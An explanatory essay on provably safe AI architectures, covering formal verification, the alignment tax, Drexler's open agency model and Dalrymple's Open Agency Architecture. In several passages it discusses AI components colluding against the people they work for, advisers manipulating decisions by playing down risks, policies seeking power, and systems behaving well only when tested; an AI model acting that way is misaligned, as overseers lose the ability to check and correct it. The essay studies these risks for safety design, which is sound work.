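# Provably Safe AI Architectures and the Alignment Tax

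## What a safety proof is and what the alignment tax is

Provably safe AI research aims to build artificial intelligence systems whose safety rests on mathematical proof. Most AI systems in use today are built with mainstream deep learning, in which developers train a large neural network, a function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called "weights", end to end on data and then test how it behaves. As a rule, nobody proves anything about the result, and nobody can tell from the weights alone what the network will do. Two families of designs try to change this. Open agency architectures split an AI system into separate components and human decisions, with plans passing between them in readable form so that people or programs can check each part. Inductive program synthesis produces programs that people can read instead of weights. Some of these designs would replace neural networks,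 and others would enclose them. The designs require more money or time, or reduce performance, and researchers call this the alignment tax.

### Testing and proving

Suppose that a program controls a drug pump, and that a patient may receive at most 40 units a day. Requests for doses arrive one after another, each a whole number of units, zero or more. The program keeps a running total and delivers a dose only if the total stays within the limit:

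```
total = 0
for request in requests:
    if total + request <= 40:
        deliver(request)
        total = total + request
```

A tester can run this program on only some sequences of requests, because a sequence can have any length, but a proof covers them all. The total starts at 0, and the one line that later changes it runs only when the new total is at most 40. So if the total is within the limit before a request, it is within the limit afterward, and by induction it never exceeds 40. Programmers call a statement like this, which is true at the start and preserved by every step, a loop invariant.

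The property proved here, "the total never exceeds 40", is the specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A pump that delivers nothing also satisfies it, so the proof is only as useful as the specification. The proof also assumes that the machine adds numbers correctly. On many computers whole numbers have a fixed size, and sums above about 2.1 billion commonly wrap round to large negative numbers. On such a machine, a faulty request for 2,147,483,647 units when the total is 40 produces a negative sum and passes the test, so the pump delivers the units to the patient. The proof's reasoning was valid, but it relied on a wrong model of the machine. An AI system that acts in the world needs a far larger model, called a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment.

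In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term Guaranteed Safe AI for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification. They ranked kinds of assurance from 0 to 10. Improvised tests are at level 1 and standardised tests at level 2. Levels 4 and 5 are fuzzing, in which a tool automatically generates many inputs and adapts them to provoke failures. At level 8, the tester knows how much of the system's range of states remains uncovered after a finite run. Level 9 requires a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model; a proof that failure is impossible is the special case where the bound is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

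Their case against relying on tests draws partly on past experience. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Test results also hold only while conditions stay the same. A million miles of driving without an intervention suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that estimate no longer holds if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around autonomous cars. And an AI system that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

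Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes spending twelve years mainly on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for establishing that software meets a specification. He then moved to fuzzing, a form of automated testing, because it found real bugs in industrial software of millions of lines, which formal methods could rarely handle. He still grants Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...". Engineers have therefore had to choose between weak evidence about large systems and strong evidence about small ones. Provably safe AI would require strong evidence about large systems.

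### Finding a proof and checking one

One reason to think provably safe AI might be possible is that checking a proof is easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts the list only if every step is valid. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point to a checker for the Metamath proof language that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

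Finding a proof is a search. If each step offered ten choices, a 50-step proof would be one of 10<sup>50</sup> candidates, but checking it would still mean examining only 50 steps. Breaking the goal into parts makes the search much smaller. Tegmark and Omohundro compare one search through 2<sup>2n</sup> possibilities with two searches through 2<sup>n</sup> each. For n = 20, that is about a trillion possibilities versus about two million. But someone has to find the right intermediate goals, and for most of the history of formal methods this took a highly trained person.

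An AI system can take over this work without anyone having to trust it. It writes a program and a proof certificate, a record of the proof that others can check. If the proof contains an invented step, the checker rejects it, and as Donaldson notes, the worst result is wasted time and computing. He reports that AI helped him complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics with which he had no earlier experience. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule is that AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

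People also have to remain responsible for the specification, because a checker cannot detect that a correctly proved theorem was the wrong one to prove. Now that machines write the proofs, Donaldson wants people to review and test specifications more carefully than before. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes the same point about the standard tools, which establish that a program meets its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what its author meant.

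Checking a proof takes little computation, but deciding without one whether a system has a property is much harder. A model checker explores every state a system can reach, and the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. For programs with unbounded memory, most interesting questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), AI models wrote hardware designs and a model checker tested them against specifications. A significant fraction of the checks ran out of time, even though checking is in theory far easier than designing. A scheme that relies on untrusted AI therefore gains most when the AI supplies a proof along with its design.

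### Why large neural networks resist proof

The property researchers most often try to prove about a neural network is local robustness. If a network correctly classifies an image **x₀** as class *c*, it is robust at **x₀** when it also assigns class *c* to every image **x** that differs from **x₀** by at most a small amount ε (‖**x** − **x₀**‖ ≤ ε).

Even this modest property is hard to prove. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A network with *n* such units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of active and inactive units. The verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual workaround, in which the verifier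 computes a range that contains every possible output and possibly other values. Verification with such a range, called a sound overapproximation, never certifies a false property but can fail to certify a true one.

They illustrate the loss with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels out, z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The simplest method, interval propagation, records only that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, not that they depend on the same inputs, so it concludes that z lies between −4 and 4. It therefore returns "unknown" when used to check that z never exceeds 3, even though this is true. The error compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin switched to intervals inside parts of their test networks, the final bounds moved by 2 to 6 units in four-layer networks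 and by more than 700 in a six-layer one. Tighter methods exist, but they need more memory and time.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Their example of a single competition task consists of a handwritten-digit classifier, one image, one value of ε and a time limit. The size of network that tools can handle depends on what they check. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit for general software verifiers, which analyse a network as program code, at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. Specialised tools can handle much larger networks, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a completed proof for a property of a large image classifier. That proof covered only one set of inputs, so it is far narrower than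 a proof about a language model's general behaviour would be.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that language models pose an additional problem because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token prompts. A proof therefore has to use some structure in the model or in the set of inputs.

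A safety proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. Robustness can be written as a formula, but there is no formula for "never helps anyone to build a weapon". Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is difficult to define formally, but suggest that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, engineers can state that a car must not hit anything without defining what it means for the car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian.

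Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that the insides of language models are too messy to verify easily, and that powerful deployed systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks. They think networks are powerful because they learn easily. Small changes to the weights produce measurable improvements, so training can proceed gradually. Once a network has found a good algorithm, they expect that ordinary software could run it with no loss of performance. This is a conjecture, and it assumes that someone can translate the algorithm from the network into software. They worry that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as a human, which would be a late stage for a safety measure to become available.

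### Readable, verifiable, proved safe

People who hope to replace networks with code tend to conflate three properties. A program is readable if a person can follow what it does. It is verifiable if available tools can determine, in reasonable time, whether it meets a given specification. It is proved safe if someone has produced a valid proof that it meets a safety specification, relative to a model of the environment it runs in.

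A readable program is not necessarily easy to verify or safe. A child can follow the few lines of code that halve a number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one, and repeat until it reaches 1. Lothar Collatz raised the question of whether this program always stops in the 1930s, and mathematicians failed to answer it for decades. Conversely, a verifier can certify the robustness of a small neural network whose weights nobody can interpret. A program can also be both readable and easy to verify and still do harm, if nobody has checked it or if the check used the wrong specification.

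Inductive program synthesis is the task of finding a program that explains given examples, such as [2, 5] → [5, 2], [1, 3, 4] → [4, 3, 1] and [6, 7] → [7, 6]. A synthesiser tries combinations of functions from a small programming language until one reproduces all three outputs. Both "reverse the list" and "sort the list from largest to smallest" work, because every input happens to be in ascending order. Given [9, 1], however, the first program returns [1, 9] and the second returns [9, 1]. A person can read the program to see which rule it uses and add a fourth example if it is the wrong one, which is an advantage over a neural network that has learned one of the rules in its weights. The search takes most of the computation. With 20 functions to choose from, there are 64 million sequences of six functions and about 4 quadrillion sequences of twelve. The resulting program is readable, at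 least while it stays short, and its explicit structure usually makes verification easier. But matching the examples doesn't prove that the program is safe, so a safety proof has to be done separately.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, lost performance or delay that comes with building a safe AI system instead of the best available unsafe one. "Alignment" here means making an AI system act as people intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the extremes. If the tax is zero, developers lose nothing by aligning their systems, so they have no reason to deploy unaligned ones. If the tax is total, aligning a system makes it useless, so developers can only choose between an unaligned system and none.

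The idea goes back to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017. The essay, now the Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time*, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One is careful enough to have a better than 25 per cent chance of success, and the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project needed two years, the careful one would need at least three, and if it needed ten, at least twelve. He argued by analogy with NASA, which has produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, and with rockets, where most of the cost goes into preventing explosions. These analogies make some delay plausible but don't establish how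 long it would be. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, popularised the term "tax" and distinguished two responses to it. Companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

Costs of different kinds affect developers differently. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asked separately how a safe system compares with its rivals in performance, in cost and in date. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, drew a similar distinction in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which appeared by January 2023:

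- A **performance tax** is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned system. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing needed to make up the loss. If the aligned model must answer every question twice, with the better answer kept, the tax is 100 per cent. If it must answer four times on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent, though counting only the three additional runs, as in the first example, gives 30.
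- A **development tax** is the money and labour spent on alignment. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was 5 to 20 per cent of the development cost of GPT-3, the model underneath it.
- A **time-to-deployment tax** is delay. Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10 per cent performance tax may be prohibitive, since customers can easily change supplier. InstructGPT at first did worse than its base model on some question-answering and translation tests, but OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. On ordinary requests, people preferred the version with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, so the tax on those requests was negative. These early figures concern training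 on human ratings, which doesn't prove anything about a system, and they give little idea of how large the tax would be for a provably safe one.

Proving that an AI system is safe involves all three taxes. Experts have to write the specification and the world model. A small change to a program can require a large change to its proof, which delays new versions. The interval example also shows a performance tax. A gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's output or action through only if it passes verification, would block that harmless network because its verifier could not confirm a true statement. To evaluate a claim of provable safety, a reader therefore needs to know what the proof guarantees, which model of the world it assumes, at what scale the method has worked, and how much expert work, delay and lost performance it involves.

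## Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes giving large, consequential tasks to open agencies, which have separate parts and readable plans, rather than to a single AI agent that forms its plans internally and carries them out itself. His essay *The Open Agency Model*, which appeared by February 2023, argues that good organisation can produce safe results from components that only "usually do approximately what humans intend". He bases his case on an analogy with well-run human institutions and an argument about when AI systems could conspire, but offers no theorem to support it.

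### From AI services to open agencies

The essay grew out of an earlier dispute about what advanced AI would look like. Writers on AI risk had usually imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one agent that improves itself until it surpasses people at everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started instead from how companies develop AI, as had a London talk with the same title (Drexler, 2018). Engineers build a system for a task such as translation, test it, release it and use what they learn to build the next one. As AI takes over more of this research, progress speeds up, but the systems that do the research can remain separate from the products they develop.

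Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services, a collection of AI systems that can together perform any task, including developing new services. He meant "comprehensive" to be equivalent to "general" in AGI, so an AGI agent could do nothing that the services could not. He therefore saw little practical reason to build one. Customers want tasks done, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and services would do all of them. A single agent would need the same abilities and also one overall goal that motivated every useful task and no harmful ones.

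Drexler thought a world of AI services would still have risks. Anyone with access to the services could use them to build an AGI agent, and he expected that somebody would unless others actively prevented it. Criminals could also use the services. He warned that connected services might begin to behave like an agent without being designed to, and called for more research on how to prevent this.

Large language models later gave the idea a more concrete form. A language model need not have a goal of its own, and it can produce many different answers to a prompt, most of which users discard. Drexler saw this as a natural way to generate plans and built the open agency model around it.

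### Planning a power-grid upgrade

Suppose that a power company expects peak demand to grow by 30 per cent in ten years, and that its main transmission line already runs close to its limit on hot evenings. An open agency might handle the upgrade as follows:

1. Managers describe what they want in ordinary language, including the budget, the deadline and the number of power cuts they would tolerate. An AI component turns this into a technical specification, which the managers correct.
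2. Several models generate plans. One proposes a second transmission line, another proposes batteries near the city, and a third proposes paying factories to use less power on hot evenings.
3. Other models criticise each plan. One simulates what happens when a line fails, one checks the costs and one looks for ways to attack the grid. The simulation reveals that the battery plan would make a hospital depend on a single substation, so the model that proposed it revises the plan.
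4. Managers and regulators choose. They receive a short list with the costs, benefits and risks of each plan, without any plan that is worse than another in every respect.
5. Separate components draft the contracts, order the equipment and schedule the work. Each has a limited task, a budget and a deadline.
6. Monitoring systems compare spending, progress and measured demand with the plan and report to the managers. If demand grows only half as fast as expected, the managers can cancel the second phase.

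The models that generate the plans can be as opaque as any other neural network. Drexler has said that people need to be able to interpret the plans, and that understanding the process behind them matters less. If a plan comes with a poor explanation, the managers have a good reason to reject it.

Some actions on a power grid have to happen faster than people can decide. When a line short-circuits, a device has to disconnect it within a fraction of a second. In his 2019 report, Drexler accepts that automatic systems will take over such decisions, under strategies that people have approved in advance. He argues that competition puts much less pressure on people to give up the strategic choices. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a company loses little by taking another week to choose between two ten-year plans.

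However, choosing among finished plans gives people less control than it might seem. One early reader of the proposal pointed out that a choice among *N* plans conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what people want. For three plans, that is about 1.6 bits. Even a choice among four billion plans would convey only about 32 bits, while a detailed plan contains many thousands of bits. The models therefore supply nearly all the content, and people also need to guide the plans through specifications and repeated feedback.

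The models might also manipulate the managers' choice. Let *p* be the probability that the managers adopt a plan and *v* the benefit if they do. A model trained to maximise *p* × *v* can raise its score by making adoption more likely, for example by playing down the risks. Drexler recommends training advisers on *v* alone, the expected result if people follow the advice, so that persuasion doesn't raise the score. This works only if someone can accurately estimate *v* for plans that nobody has carried out, and Drexler concedes that companies competing for customers may prefer advisers that make their advice appealing.

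### Which safety problems the structure addresses

Drexler's essay and report contrast agents and agencies in several respects, each connected with a familiar problem in AI safety.

| | Single agent | Open agency | Problem it is meant to ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Internal, and the agent may defend them | Supplied by people in prompts | An AI system resists correction |
| Plans | Internal and possibly secret | Written out and compared by independent critics | People cannot tell what a system intends |
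| Memory | May accumulate as the agent learns and changes itself | Fixed models treat each problem afresh, and developers control what they retain | A system pursues a hidden aim across many tasks |
| Lifetime | Open-ended | Limited by the task, its deadline and its budget | A system gathers power for later use |
| Actions | One agent carries out its own plan | Different components take small steps under supervision | A single mistake in setting the goal is irreversible |

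Some of these advantages don't require an agency. A developer can give a single agent a deadline and a budget, and require it to write out its plan. Having many parts doesn't make a system easy to correct, either. Companies and governments consist of replaceable people, yet they can defend their goals stubbornly. An open agency's distinctive advantage is that the component that writes a plan neither approves it nor carries it out. A planning model that hid a weakness in the grid's control software would have to get it past the critics and the managers, and then rely on other components to install it.

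This arrangement provides fault tolerance, so the system can still work safely when some of its parts fail. Suppose each of the three critics misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. All three miss it only one time in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spot. Drexler's model gives no way to prove which figure applies. An open agency with no formal verifier would therefore not reach the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues count as strong guarantees on their scale of kinds of assurance. Drexler claims only that separate roles and small steps make imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic.

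The structure also requires more computing. In the grid example, three models each write a plan and three critics examine each plan, which makes 12 runs instead of one, before any revisions. If every run uses the same amount of computing, the alignment tax on planning is 1,100 per cent by Leike's measure of additional computing. The expense would be trivial for a project that buys transmission lines, but it could be prohibitive for a service that answers millions of questions cheaply. Drexler recommends agencies for tasks like building a factory or developing a drug, where organisations already pay for competing proposals, reviews and audits. He accepts that a single agent may be more efficient for a narrow task, such as driving a car.

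### Whether capable components would collude

All these checks fail if the components cooperate against the people they work for. Drexler argued in 2019 that such collusion is fragile, and he repeats the argument almost unchanged in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Collusion is easier when there are few components, when a scheme can succeed without all of them, and when they have similar histories and objectives. It is also easier when they communicate freely, when they make repeated decisions and can observe one another's actions, and when they all know that these conditions hold. Developers can reverse each condition, often for ordinary commercial reasons. For example, competing models produce better proposals, and independent auditors catch more mistakes.

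Diversity among components makes a scheme more likely to be exposed. Suppose that a scheme needs 20 components to stay silent and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If the components behave independently, the chance that at least one exposes the scheme is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. If they are copies of one model that all respond in the same way, the chance is still 5 per cent. Adding components helps only if the scheme needs every one of them. If any ten would be enough, a larger system provides more potential participants.

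Yudkowsky objects that it is hubris to expect 20 systems far more intelligent than people not to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them all. Even two systems with different goals could agree to take control from humans and divide the gains. Each could predict the other's reasoning, and could cooperate only if it expected the other to do the same. Humans could not predict the systems well enough to join such a bargain.

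Drexler responds that Yudkowsky treats every intelligent system as a mind with aims of its own, whereas a system can perform a task extremely well without having any. He argues only that some arrangements of capable systems would not collude, and says that to dismiss the whole approach, his critics would need something like a theorem showing that all of them would. He is right about the logic, but anyone who builds a particular agency still has to show that it is one of the safe arrangements. Dalrymple, whose position is between the two, accepts that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this requires careful design and many components. In an unconstrained game between just two systems, he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as they become superintelligent.

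In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another. This is strong evidence against relying on large numbers of agents, or on isolation that nobody has verified. It is much weaker evidence against Drexler's main claim, because the agents were not diverse. Similar agents that find a way to communicate meet two of his conditions for collusion. A proper test of his claim would need components that have different training and opposed objectives but could gain by colluding. Such diversity may be hard to achieve. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and running more copies of the best model is easier than finding several different models that are equally good.

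### Whether the parts can match a single agent

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the services approach in July 2022, in a dialogue with an "Imaginary Eric" that he warned might misrepresent Drexler. He argued that if AI is divided into services, either the services lack what makes general intelligence powerful and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. In the grid example, a component that orders transformers could be quite limited, but one that invents a new kind of power grid might need general intelligence.

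The difficulty also exists in a milder form: more powerful services are harder to make safe, and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Soares also worried about timing. He expects AI systems to reach a point where their abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but their alignment does not. If a less careful project reached that point with a single system, he thinks it could cause a catastrophe before people using separate services could prevent it.

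Drexler replies that he never assumed the components had to be limited in intelligence. His essay describes roles, and a large model of any ability could fill any or all of them. This answers the objection that the services would be too weak. To address the danger from a powerful component, he relies on the collusion argument that even if a component is untrustworthy, its plans still have to pass independent checks. He has also said that he did not offer comprehensive AI services as a solution to alignment. He meant that alignment problems would probably arise in a different setting than people had assumed, and that some would be easier to solve there and others harder.

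His answer makes the agency's safety depend heavily on diversity. If a developer puts the most capable model in every role, the agency gains the ability that Soares thought would be missing, but loses the independence that makes the checks useful. Using weaker models as critics preserves more independence, but they may not understand a plan from a much more capable planner.

Dalrymple accepts more of Soares's argument. His reply refers to the formal version of an open agency that he had proposed in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He agrees that the component that does the engineering would have enough general intelligence to be dangerous. In his design, formal specifications and model checking would direct it towards the intended objective. He also grants that his plan avoids the central problem if that problem is to build a system to which humanity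 would happily defer forever. He regards the plan as a compromise in case powerful AI arrives before anyone solves that problem. His design reduces the need for diverse critics, but it requires people to write a specification that captures what they want.

Neither reply shows that an agency would perform as well as the best single agent. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) give a reason to think it might do better. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, they argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs should come from groups of AI agents that think in different ways, rather than from a single superintelligent agent. They base this on formal results about complex systems and on research into organisations and science. If they are right, the diversity that an open agency needs for safety would also improve its work, which would offset some of the alignment tax. But their argument is about discovery,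 whereas an agency planning a power grid also has to wait for human approval and stay within fixed limits. A direct test would give an open agency and a single agent the same tasks and the same budget.

### Multi-agent systems in 2025 and 2026

Drexler sees his model as an extension of ordinary practice. When someone uses AI to plan a journey, the system suggests several routes, the traveller chooses one and the system books it. In 2025 he wrote that organisations tend to move towards the agency pattern as they adopt AI step by step. His later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (published by January 2026), still favours structured workflows without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes Drexler's view in his newsletter, *Import AI 441*, as a shift from single systems to an ecology of AI that institutions need to direct.

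The multi-agent systems of 2025 and 2026 follow the open agency model only in part. Typically, one model divides a job into pieces and sends written instructions to other agents, and sometimes another agent reviews the results. As in an open agency, the work is divided and people can usually read the messages. But the agents are often copies of one model with different prompts, so the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. The coordinating model often both writes the plan and directs its execution, roles that Drexler would separate. Many of these systems also start work without offering anyone a choice of plans, because their developers want them to finish long tasks with little supervision. A company could bring such a system closer to an open agency by using critics from different developers and requiring a person to approve each plan, but it would have to pay for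 the additional models and wait for approval.

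## Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for an open agency that relies on a formal proof, rather than the judgement of independent critics, to decide whether an AI system may act. He published it in December 2022 under his online name, davidad. People would use AI to build a mathematical model of the world and to write down which outcomes they consider catastrophic. An AI system would then search for a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation. People would deploy the policy only if they had a proof that it was very unlikely to cause those outcomes in the model. Nobody has built such a system. In 2023 Dalrymple called the OAA more of a research agenda than an engineering plan, and put its chance of working in time at about 30 per cent.

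Dalrymple's aim is to end the "acute risk period", in which someone could cause a global catastrophe by building or misusing powerful AI, without creating worse risks than those that already exist. Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, proposes to specify only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. Success would give people time to work on the harder problem of AI that shares human values. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still sorts research agendas by the problems on Dalrymple's list.

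### From modelling to deployment

The architecture separates three activities: building the world model and eliciting people's preferences, planning within the model, and acting in real time. Dalrymple cites as a precedent MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. He thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, which suggests that a single general network trained end to end is not always the most capable design. But MuZero's model is an opaque neural network, so its success doesn't show that a model people can read would work as well.

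Suppose several governments want an AI system to supply clean water to a dry region. An agenda-setting system helps their representatives agree on which outcomes and principles are open to negotiation. AI services called modellers then turn existing science into a formal model of the region's rainfall, aquifers, pumps and inhabitants. People review this model much as programmers review code. Some modellers search for events that the model allows but that would surprise a hydrologist, since these might reveal mistakes.

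Other services, the elicitors, help people express what they want in the model's formal language. "No household loses its drinking water" might become a minimum daily flow to each house. Some elicitors search for futures that meet every written condition but that people would hate, such as one in which the system drains a neighbouring country's river. Two version-control systems, like those programmers use for code, record each edit to the model and the preferences, who approved it and where people disagree. The preferences depend on the model, so if modellers split one aquifer into two, someone has to rewrite every condition that mentions it.

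Planning begins with model-based reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error inside the model. A verified simulator then uses an algorithm called branch and bound to look for ways the policy could go wrong. Suppose the chance of a water shortage must stay below 5 per cent for any seasonal rainfall between 0 and 400 millimetres. The simulator computes an upper bound of 8 per cent for the whole range. This is too high, but the bound may be loose, so the simulator splits the range at 150 millimetres and gets bounds of 4 and 1 per cent for the two parts, which together prove the condition. An untrusted AI system can suggest where to split, since a bad suggestion only wastes computing time.

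The designers also need a score that doesn't reward the policy for gaining power. A policy that maximises the probability of supplying water could always raise that probability slightly by controlling more of the region. Dalrymple would cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98 per cent, beyond which more control would not raise it. The score would also fall as events diverged from what would have happened without powerful AI. Because a policy could keep the divergence small by forcing people to behave as predicted, he would make the model highly uncertain about human behaviour, so that leaving people alone becomes the best way to limit the divergence. A commenter asked how anyone could define divergence when every useful action changes later events in countless small ways. Elsewhere Dalrymple suggests comparing the results of the system's intervention with futures in which the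 goal happens to come about anyway, but he gives no worked example.

The governments will probably disagree about which policy is best. A bargaining solver estimates how much each policy is worth to each government and looks for the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the governments' gains over a fallback. In Dalrymple's version, the fallback is a lottery in which one randomly selected government chooses the policy. Suppose that policy P is worth 9 units to the first government and 1 to the second, Q is worth 6 to each, and R is worth 1 to the first and 9 to the second. The lottery would give each government 5 units on average. Only Q gives both of them more, so the solver selects Q.

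The lottery's winner may choose only policies that leave nobody worse off than without superintelligence. One commenter on Dalrymple's list argued that two fanatics could then block every policy that benefits anyone, if each regards any improvement in a heretic's life as a loss and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. The mathematics does not determine whose preferences count, so somebody has to decide before the solver can run. Kolly and Segerie (2023) ask in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread, whether the parties should be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each should have.

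Finally, the governments review the chosen policy. They receive reports on its likely effects and on what will probably happen without it. They then decide whether to deploy it by a weighted vote or a similar procedure. The deployed policy makes abstract decisions, such as how much water to take from each aquifer, and sets tasks for narrower policies that open valves or repair pumps. Every policy has a time limit. Separate components combine readings from many sensors, so that one faulty or manipulated sensor does less damage.

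### Credal sets and the worst case

An ordinary probabilistic model requires a probability for everything, including which of several scientific theories is correct. Often nobody has a good basis for these numbers, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple would represent it with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted mixture of its members. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, builds on such sets and evaluates a decision by its expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set.

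Suppose hydrologists have three models of the region and cannot say how likely each is to be right. The table shows the probability of serious harm under two policies, and the limit is 5 per cent.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Equal-weight average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1% | 2% | 4% | 2.3% | 4% |
| Policy B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% | 3.1% | 9% |

Both policies pass if the hydrologists give the models equal weight and take the average. Only A passes in the worst case. With averaging, they would reject B only if they gave model 3 a weight of about 55 per cent or more, so the result depends on a number that they have no good way to choose. The worst-case check requires no weights. For a credal set *C*, the condition on a policy π is

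max<sub>P ∈ C</sub> P<sub>π</sub>(harm) ≤ 0.05.

The set contains infinitely many mixtures, but a verifier needs to check only the three original models. A mixture with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ gives a harm probability of *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃, which cannot exceed the largest of *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃.

The approach still uses probabilities within each model. A check that rejected any policy that could cause harm would reject both A and B, since neither has a zero in its row. Dalrymple hopes the combination will exclude dangerous policies while still admitting useful ones.

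Even in this small example, caution means rejecting policy B in favour of policy A, although B is ten times safer under models 1 and 2. Adding models can raise the worst case but never lower it, and a fourth model that gave A a harm probability of 6 per cent would leave the governments with no acceptable policy. The check also gives no protection against a danger that all the models omit. Kolly and Segerie accept that credal sets help with known possibilities that are hard to quantify, but not with possibilities that nobody has considered.

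### Four assumptions and the promise of a harmless failure

Dalrymple sets out four assumptions, which he considers plausible, and argues that if any of them is false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". His argument works when the system fails to produce a proof, but it is much weaker when the system produces a valid proof from a wrong model or an incomplete specification.

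The **scientific sufficiency hypothesis** is that people and AI systems can build a world model that people can fully understand and that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period. Dalrymple would discard anything an AI system learned about the world that people could not understand. He thinks this restriction is feasible for world models but not for policies. The rules of Go are simple, for example, but nobody fully understands the best way to play. He also expects the modellers mainly to organise existing science, and the inventive engineering to happen during planning.

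The model would have to cover everything from quantum chemistry to human society. Kolly and Segerie say that simulating even one room molecule by molecule is not feasible, so the model needs different laws at different scales and rules for moving between them. While a robot does a chemistry experiment, for example, the model has to include the reactions that might cause an explosion, but it can usually ignore them afterwards. The modelling language would need to combine several kinds of mathematics that scientists normally use separately, such as differential equations with random terms and Markov chains, which describe random jumps between states. Experts would then have to check the result. Kosoy has claimed that only three people fully understand the main writings on infra-Bayesianism, which would be a serious obstacle for a large international project.

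Some failures of this assumption would be obvious, such as a model that predicts measurements badly, takes too long to run or remains incomprehensible to its reviewers. But if the model predicts existing measurements well and omits a mechanism that only a very capable AI system would exploit, the verifier cannot detect the omission. Critics of guaranteed safety dispute whether any model can be good enough to rule this out.

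The **deontic sufficiency hypothesis**, which concerns the specification, is that people can find an understandable set of conditions that would make humanity's survival very likely, and that a policy can meet them. Each condition assigns a number to a whole course of events, 0 for no violation and negative for violations. The conditions can be much simpler than a full account of ethics. Dalrymple's analogy, as Kolly and Segerie report it, is that you can protect your hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels even if you know nothing about music.

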